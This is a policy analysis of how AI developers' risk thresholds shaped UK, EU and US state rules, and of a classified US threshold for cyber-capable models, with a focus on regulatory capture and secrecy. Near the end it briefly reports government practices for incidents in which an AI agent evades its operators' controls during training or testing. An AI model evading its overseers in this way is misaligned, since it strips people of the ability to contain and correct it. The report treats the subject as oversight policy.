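The classifier is closer to what economists call a club good than to a public good. Everyone can use a public good, such as street lighting, and nobody can be kept from using it. Members can share a club good without using it up, but outsiders can't have it. NNSA can refuse to share its indicators with anyone, and it is very unlikely to give them to DeepSeek. A small American company without cleared staff or a government agreement might also find them hard to get.

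It would help to know whether NNSA invited other developers in 2024 and they declined, and whether it now gives the same list on the same terms to any American company that asks. NNSA could answer both questions without revealing any of the indicators.

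## How company risk thresholds entered government guidance and law

Officials keep their nuclear indicators secret, but developers publish their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in safety frameworks. These policies explain which model abilities would concern the developer and how it would respond. Governments have borrowed from these frameworks since 2023, and California now requires the largest developers to publish one.

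### What three companies count as dangerous

The Anthropic wording in this table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes the versions current that December. OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have changed its text since.

| Threshold | Who gets help | With what weapon | How much help | Compared with |
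|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Chemical or biological, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team" | New weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | The best AI models of 2023 |
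| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel biological threat | Enables the expert, or completes the whole process | Not stated |
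| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Extra "expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's concern nearly the same kind of person, someone with a little scientific training. The volunteers in the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology knew less than that and had very little laboratory experience, so the trial's results don't quite apply to either threshold.

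Neither company quantifies the help. If a model raised the success rate on a laboratory task from 5% to 10%, readers could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the rate would have doubled but nine in ten people would still fail. Researchers also can't ethically run the trial with a real weapon, so someone has to judge how far success with a harmless substitute would carry over to a real one.

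Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. In an invented example, the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 2 in 10,000 with it, so the model adds 100 expected deaths a year. An analyst who put the chance with AI at 11 in 10,000 would get 1,000 extra deaths, and no experiment could settle which figure was right. Nobody has the probabilities the formula needs, although it looks more rigorous than the wording "significantly help".

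In Anthropic's footnotes to its novel-weapons threshold, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the specialists it would otherwise need number in the hundreds. But the policy offers these details as examples, so a company official could defend a different reading. The comparison with COVID-19 also sets a very high bar that hardly any chemical weapon could reach, so the threshold is in effect about biology.

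The fixed baselines are a strength because they don't rise as new models come out. OpenAI's baseline is always the tools available in 2021, whereas the baseline in the institutes' 2024 tests rose with each release.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that its risk thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic says it adopted the safeguards as a precaution. The company made this cautious choice alone, and another company could draw the opposite conclusion from the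 same evidence.

### From one company's policy to statute

METR says that it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and that the first company policy, Anthropic's, followed that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says the 2023 policy defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

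The British government took up the idea 38 days later in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The document was a companion to the safety policies that the government had asked leading companies to publish before the Bletchley Park summit. It covers nine processes, six of which many leading companies had already promised to follow in July 2023. "Responsible capability scaling" was not among those six, and it closely resembles Anthropic's policy in name and content.

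| Date | Text | Carried over | Changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | The starting point: thresholds set in advance, safeguards for each, a promise to pause | |
| October 2023 | UK *Emerging processes* | Thresholds, safeguards, readiness to pause | Optional; adds testable observations and consultation with governments |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Thresholds, safeguards, a promise to stop | Sixteen companies sign; each sets its own thresholds |
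| July 2024 | NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk | Planning around a level of risk the developer won't accept | Voluntary; covers misuse only |
| 2024–2025 | Frontier Model Forum papers | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Company methods become "industry practices" |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Tiers based on capability; no release unless the risk is acceptable | Tiers must be measurable; four risks are compulsory |
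| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | A published framework with thresholds | No duty to pause; the developer must obey its own framework |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | A published framework | Follows California's approach and gives up a planned ban on unreasonably risky releases |

The British text was in some ways stricter than the company policies. It called for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Few, if any, of the thresholds quoted above would meet this standard. It also suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds as an early warning, and consulting outsiders, including government, when deciding on thresholds, because the risks fall on the public.

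At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether their models had breached them (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*). Four more companies joined later. The AI Security Institute says it invited companies and researchers to a closed conference in September 2024 on designing safety frameworks, which lawmakers later made compulsory.

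NIST's draft on misuse risk, which it revised in January 2025, dates from the same period. The draft, which is separate from the agency's later one on benchmark evaluations, recommends that developers decide in advance what level of misuse risk they would refuse to accept, but developers choose that level themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum presented the companies' methods collectively. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests of whether a model could increase risks to public safety, and describes its contents as "emerging industry practices" rather than the practices of any single company. An earlier Forum paper, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, acknowledges that the measurement of AI safety is immature, so the "best practices" in its title are not necessarily proven.

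Europe adopted the promise to stop, but American statutes leave it out. California requires developers to describe how they assess risk before they deploy a model, and its law sets no level of risk at which they must hold back. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law, and that version takes effect in January 2027.

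### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer therefore chooses the thresholds, and the state can penalise it for failing to comply with its own framework.

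In the bread example, suppose a model helps seven more beginners in every twenty bake a good loaf. A company with a threshold of eight would not have to do anything, while a company with a threshold of five would have to put a supervisor beside the ovens. Both would be complying with a law like SB 53.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses the phrase for much larger harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its novel-weapons threshold refers to a pandemic that killed millions. An attack that killed 500 people would meet California's definition but could fall far below that threshold. Anthropic says it deals with such statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so the policy that journalists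 and researchers usually quote isn't the one written to satisfy the law.

The EU Code gives developers less discretion. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to the public, and the Code gives them a way to show that they comply. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from claiming that its model has passed every threshold and that nothing further applies, but the company can still set the next threshold far beyond the model's current capabilities.

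METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, written to fit the Code and SB 53. It includes sample definitions but notes that the Code does not prescribe them and that developers should feel free to choose others. One sample sets a measurable threshold, which a model reaches if, with proper elicitation, it can solve half of a set of hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two testers could disagree about which challenges to use, but this definition leaves much less room for disagreement than "significantly help".

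There is a good case for letting developers set thresholds, because the technology changes faster than laws do and developers understand their models better than lawmakers. A number written into a 2025 statute might be useless by 2027. SB 53 also requires developers to publish their thresholds, so critics can compare them. But legally requiring companies to keep their own promises gives their lawyers a reason to make those promises modest. Anthropic's decision to keep its legal document separate from its main policy is consistent with that incentive, though Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on its most important measures.

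### Who was in the room for the EU Code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the Code. Drafting began in autumn 2024, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The Code was published on 10 July 2025. Its content mattered because the Commission's AI Office can demand information from providers of the riskiest models, order safety measures, have a model taken off the market and impose fines, as Paskov and colleagues describe.

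Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the big model providers had privileged access. The companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants contributed through large online meetings and written comments. The groups argued that this had helped the companies weaken the text.

The Commission disclosed the workshops in its published description of the process. It said that it had invited providers because the Code was mainly addressed to them, and that the workshops were in addition to the plenary meetings open to everyone. This is a reasonable ground for consulting the companies separately, since they would have to carry out the measures. It answers the complaint about balance less well, because the Code also affects the people it protects, and they had no equivalent workshops.

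The Code's drafts are better evidence of company influence than the list of attendees. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The change brought the Code closer to company practice, because hardly any of the big developers' frameworks covered discrimination. The chairs may have had a sound reason of their own, since the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and much weaker models can also discriminate. The order of events is consistent with company lobbying but doesn't prove that it caused the change.

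### Influence and other explanations

In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped company risk policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws, and that their principles had helped to inform early policy. It also said it had set out to encourage exactly the kind of transparency frameworks that California, New York and the EU now require. GovAI agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of requirements. The match between Anthropic's stated intention and the result is strong evidence of influence, but not of harm, since a company can set a good example and hope that governments copy it.

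But people moving between organizations could also have spread the idea. METR, which claims to have introduced it, doesn't build frontier models. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later joined the US institute, and several senior staff at the British institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people could have put thresholds into government guidance because they believed in them, without any company asking. That would make deliberate capture less likely, but not what James Kwak calls "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's view of the world. The timing can't show which explanation is right, because the same few people were involved in 2023 either way.

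Officials may also have had nothing else to start from. Paskov and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that no standards existed for evaluating general-purpose models. An official with five weeks to write a document before a summit would naturally use the one worked example.

This explains the speed well but incompletely, because other industries had been managing dangerous technology for decades. The British document mentions reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard principle in British safety law, as something companies might use. Paskov and colleagues list existing rules for evaluating chemicals and medical devices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, includes conflict with established risk management frameworks among its main classes of unsolved problem. So officials had an alternative in which a public authority decides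 how much risk is tolerable. They may not have chosen it because nobody could estimate the probabilities for AI, which would be a good reason.

Influence has run in the other direction too. Much of METR's template derives from the EU Code and SB 53, and METR coloured the text to show which parts come from each. The Code also differs from company practice in ways that indicate the leading developers did not dictate it. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber attack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only two of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, three months before the Code made assessing manipulation compulsory. Microsoft preferred "qualitative" thresholds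 for their flexibility, but the Code requires measurable ones.

Legal pressure explains changes from 2025 onwards, such as new sections on external assessment and shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, but it does not explain how the thresholds began. No law of this kind existed when Anthropic published its first policy or when Britain adopted the idea a month later.

The six-month interval for reassessing models may show how hard it is to trace company influence on the EU Code. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in October it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). METR's 2025 template for the Code has developers reassess their most capable models at least every six months. The Code's drafters may have followed Anthropic, or they may have decided on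 their own that twice a year was reasonable. Without the drafting records, either is possible.

California offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was, and others shared this objection. Still, the industry had asked for a weaker law and got one. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which requires disclosure instead. This is the best candidate for regulatory capture in this history, if any step counts as that, but the companies achieved it through ordinary lobbying and did not need influence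 over test methods.

### Thresholds that moved after governments had relied on them

Governments that write a company's framework into law, or refer to it in guidance, assume that the framework will stay the same or improve, but the companies never promised that. Anthropic and the British government both said from the start that thresholds would need revision, and some later revisions have weakened the policies.

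The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed in May 2024, contain no such exception.

In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its security standard for models that reach the lower weapons threshold. The standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the timing invites suspicion because it came just before the standard first took effect that same month. European drafters did not adopt the change, since METR's template includes measures against insider threats.

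The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separated the plans Anthropic would carry out whatever others did from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

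Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its rewritten policy also added regular public risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. But the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and governments had taken up the idea of pausing in 2023 and 2024 on the understanding that companies would stop if they had to.

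Anthropic's new policy also allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that its models add little danger given the AI systems already available. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The approval requirement is a useful check, but marginal risk analysis brings back the moving baseline that the thresholds avoid. If a model crosses a threshold fixed against the AI of 2023, the company can still justify releasing it by pointing to what its rivals sell in 2026.

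In May 2026 Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold, a change it calls a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, the older text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer text covers only models that could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon.

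A model that makes a competent team twice as fast but can't replace the rare expert on whom the project depends would plausibly have crossed the old threshold, but it would not cross the new one. Anthropic says the new wording "better" tracks the threat it is worried about. That could be correct, since a shortage of experts may well be what stops such projects. But the change appears in the release document for a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic redefined the threshold while measuring a product against it, which a bank or drug company would not be allowed to do.

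Other gaps have received little attention. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current pair of weapons thresholds covers only chemical and biological ones. None of the four thresholds in the current policy covers cyberattacks, the danger the US government has focused on most this year. Anthropic does more than its policy requires in these areas, since it runs a nuclear classifier and tests its models' hacking skills. However, a law that relies on a developer's own thresholds covers only the risks the developer chooses to include.

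These changes are all public because Anthropic publishes its old versions alongside the new ones and explains the differences, so it looks worse here than companies that disclose less about their revisions. SB 53 should make other companies' changes easier to track. It requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, though no official has to approve the change.

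### Good practice and the leading developers

Some rules define good conduct by what the leading companies already do. The 2023 British document drew on processes that "some frontier AI organisations are already implementing" and on ideas from academia and civil society. It described its contents as a potential menu for a very small number of companies, and said those companies would be best placed to judge which items applied to them.

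SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't specify who decides when consensus exists. If competitors must all agree, the least willing of them can keep a practice from qualifying. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by four of the largest developers, is the obvious place to look for such a consensus.

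The EU Code takes nearly the opposite approach. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the Code defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going "beyond best practice". Under this definition, a single company that invents a better safeguard can raise the standard for every signatory. That is good for safety, though it could be hard on smaller firms. Leading companies also have some control over the standard, because they do much of the research that advances the forefront.

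The Code's security rules also depend on what other developers have released. According to METR's template, a developer need not protect a model's parameters from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Protecting such a model would achieve little, because a stronger one is already free. But the duty covers fewer models whenever anyone releases a stronger open-weight model, even a competitor with no interest in safety.

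Britain is now trying to write down good practice with the companies' help. In a September speech, the prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of models.

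AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort. It would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It draws on three years of testing with industry and bodies such as the American centre.

The approach makes good sense because AISI has no power to impose requirements, and a practice that engineers helped design is more likely to work inside a company. AISI has also examined several developers' models from the inside, so unlike an industry body writing alone, it can challenge a claim that something is impossible when a competitor already does it.

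The plan could have legal effects outside Britain, where AISI has no authority, because rules elsewhere refer to standards. If AISI and the leading developers voluntarily agreed on a practice and a standards organisation adopted it, a large developer in California would have to explain how it incorporates that standard, and a company accused of falling short in Europe could cite it as the norm. This hasn't happened yet, and standards organisations are slow.

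Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express. Microsoft already has a partnership with AISI on evaluating dangerous capabilities. AISI names "industry and others" as its collaborators, and who those others are will determine whether anyone in the discussion is likely to ask for a threshold that developers do not want.

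## The classified US threshold for cyber-capable models

In 2026 the United States set a threshold for models that are good at hacking and classified it, whereas AISI is developing its best practice in public. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

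According to the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the scheme has five parts:

1. The agencies build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, if appropriate, others at the Pentagon.
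3. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners. Several news reports say they end at public release, which could be much later. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. The order does not specify how long the partners would then have the model before its public release.

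Under section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3. Within weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department used separate export powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models, a move that developers deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed.

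### From the Mythos warning to the June order

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that the administration began to move faster in April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release. In May, some of Trump's allies asked for much more than he eventually ordered. An open letter organised by the group Humans First and signed by his former strategist Stephen Bannon, among others, called for mandatory safety tests before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the letter compared these tests to aircraft certification and controls on nuclear material.

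Officials disagreed over model testing. National cyber director Sean Cairncross and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House AI adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, regardless of who ran it.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the first signing, planned for 21 May. Sacks's reported warning was about testing in general, so it doesn't show that he stopped the May version. Officials were working on another draft by 24 May, and Trump signed the final order nine days later. It is unclear whether the version Trump dropped was the one that reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model.

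The announcement of CAISI's newest agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website that month. According to Hindustan Times, White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed the order.

Developers did fairly well in this process because the scheme is voluntary and gives the government only a short time with a model. But OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's power, and the order gave the decisive role to the NSA instead. Developers would probably have chosen a different agency if they had written the order.

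### The August deadline and the draft

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government's list of records, which a lawsuit later forced it to produce, includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The agencies therefore seem to have finished the framework on time, but it is less clear whether the NSA had finished its benchmarks by then.

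Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* relays the story, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the three companies reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework on 4 August, hours before the White House briefed companies on it. Both accounts could be true if the three companies commented on an early draft and officials then finished the text without them.

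Neither tportal nor Semafor reports what the companies commented on or whether officials changed anything as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained that government reviews were inconsistent and hoped the framework would fix this, according to The Straits Times. tportal adds that companies wanted to know early whether a future model would be covered. The order also requires terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, which would also matter to the companies.

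Officials had good reason to ask developers for comments, because the order told them to design the framework "with AI developers", but their choice of developers is more troubling. An official told Axios that the administration was working with many more companies than the best-known three, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the August previews. A developer left out of the previews would have to decide whether to join the framework without having read its terms.

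### What the government keeps secret

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported. Democrats were still pressing for answers a month later, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). Their demands are easier to judge if one looks at each secret separately:

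| | Status | Who is known to have information about it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Classified | Officials; developers and researchers who need it |
| Threshold | Classified | Officials; developers and researchers who need it |
| Framework | Unclassified in August, by an official's account, but unpublished | Companies that the White House briefed |
| Names of participants | Unpublished | Officials and the companies themselves |
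| Trusted partners | Unpublished | Officials, developers and the partners |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmarks. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying them stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

A test's questions can be kept secret while other details about it are published. In the autumn, Scale AI and CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale withheld the data so that models could not learn it, but described the subjects covered and the overall results for about 30 models. The NSA probably could not describe its own test in as much detail, but it could disclose more than it has.

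If everyone knew the threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it and avoid review. But keeping the threshold classified may not prevent this, because the scheme lets developers ask about models they are still building. For example, a developer might have its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, that closely tracks the NSA's test. If it asked about four models, and officials said that those scoring 40 and 60 weren't covered but those scoring 70 and 80 were, it would know that the threshold lies between 60 and 70 on its own scale, while the public and developers outside the scheme would not. Officials could prevent this by limiting the number of questions, and perhaps they do.

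The White House has given little explanation for withholding the framework itself. According to tportal, an official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish the framework just because it was unclassified. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold details useful to attackers and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria. This is persuasive for the terms of participation, which would hardly help a hacker, but less so for the exact criteria, which could reveal what the government can measure.

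### What secrecy does to the charge of capture

The ideal evidence for or against capture should exist in the form of a draft, comments from three named companies and a final text, but the government has published none of it. Outsiders also can't compare the threshold with the developers' models, so they couldn't tell if the NSA had set it just above the ability of a favoured company's next product, or just low enough to catch a rival's.

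An honest government would also classify a test of hacking skill, so the classification alone is almost no evidence of capture. The refusal to publish an unclassified framework is a little more suspicious, because the security argument for it is weaker, but governments also keep documents private out of habit or to avoid criticism. The secrecy also hurts an honest NSA director, because the agency can't refute an accusation of favouritism by pointing to the threshold.

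The three companies reportedly saw a draft of the framework, which sets out how developers take part. There are no reports that they commented on the benchmarks or the threshold. Influence over the terms of participation could matter a lot even if it didn't move the threshold, for instance if a company secured a promise that officials would never publish its results.

Publishing a list of covered models would help outsiders without revealing any test questions. For example, AISI's simulated attacks did not clearly separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview, so if the NSA covered only one of them, researchers could ask why. The list would reveal roughly where the threshold lies, but the abilities of these models are already public.

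### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch an error, so the federation wants outside assessors to check the work. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous about the director's role, because the director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, ruling on a particular model or both.

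Like many agencies, the US Food and Drug Administration both writes and applies standards, in its case for medicines, but it publishes its rules in draft, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA's criteria will not go through public comment and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Hickok adds that it requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

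The NSA has an advantage over CAISI as a tester because it has its own hacking experts and doesn't need to hire them from the companies. That should make it harder for developers to steer the tests. But the NSA also wants to use their models, as its reported use of Mythos Preview suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA might therefore be lenient with a supplier it relies on, or it might cover as many models as it can to get them early.

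The NSA's record on technical standards also gives outsiders reason to want a check. NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its guidance in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it. The case involved encryption, not AI companies, but cryptographers found the flaw because the standard was public.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the order, developers select trusted partners in collaboration with the government, which is their clearest formal power. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

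The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that no public ones exist. A bank chosen as a partner that gets a powerful model a month early can find and repair holes in its software before its competitors can fix theirs, and a security company can use the month to build products. The developer has reason to prefer large customers over a rural hospital that may never buy anything. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which certain companies get preferential access to the most capable models.

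OpenAI has reportedly gone beyond the order's terms. *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, TecnoAndroid's Italian account of the lawsuit, says the company negotiated a private agreement to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government. The account is secondhand and doesn't name the partners. If it is accurate, the government has more say over OpenAI's customers than the order gives it, which looks more like government control of a developer than the reverse. OpenAI might still benefit, because the government would find it harder to object to the company's sales after approving its customers.

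### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that describes itself as bipartisan, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group sued on 1 September in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, but not the NSA.

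The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms of participation that companies received for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order created
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

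The government nonetheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government told Protect Democracy it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. As of early November, that was the latest reported step, and the court had not ruled on the refusal.

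The government cites three exemptions for the seven-page framework. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, the document may contain a few classified passages, or they may be referring to a different version from the one the companies saw.

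An Exemption 5 claim looks open to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that an agency can't use the exemption to withhold its "working law", the final policies it applies. Protect Democracy can argue that a finished framework is a final policy, and that a document shown to companies is no longer internal. The government can reply that a voluntary scheme isn't law. A judge may read the records in private before deciding, so the court could settle the dispute without making them public.

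Even a complete victory would not settle whether developers influenced the threshold. The threshold would stay classified, and the narrowed request doesn't clearly cover the developers' comments on the draft. Those comments might be easier to obtain than the framework because the Supreme Court, in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), refused to treat letters from outsiders pursuing their own interests as internal government communications. Officials could still try to withhold the comments as confidential business information.

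### Models reviewed so far

OpenAI says it submitted its flagship Astra model for review, according to CBS News. That doesn't establish that the NSA found Astra to be covered or that the review affected its release. Participants have no duty to publish results or even to disclose that they took part. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

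Agencies were still designing the scheme when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed and Anthropic's models were restricted, so neither case shows how it works. Developers could also choose not to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as one of the gaps in a voluntary scheme, along with criteria that are too narrow and reviews too short to find the risks.

Since October the NSA, CISA and NIST have worked in public on a closely related problem. They issued ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent evades its operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers should, for example, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. Like the framework, the practices are voluntary, but anyone can read them. The agencies also disclosed that they received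 feedback from a working group of the consortium through which companies and researchers advise NIST.

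## Whether the standards favour the developers tested first

Officials developed many of their testing methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This could disadvantage start-ups, developers of open-weight models, and Chinese companies, whose models CAISI tests without an agreement. A rule that is hard on one of these groups may not affect the others.

### What researchers have measured

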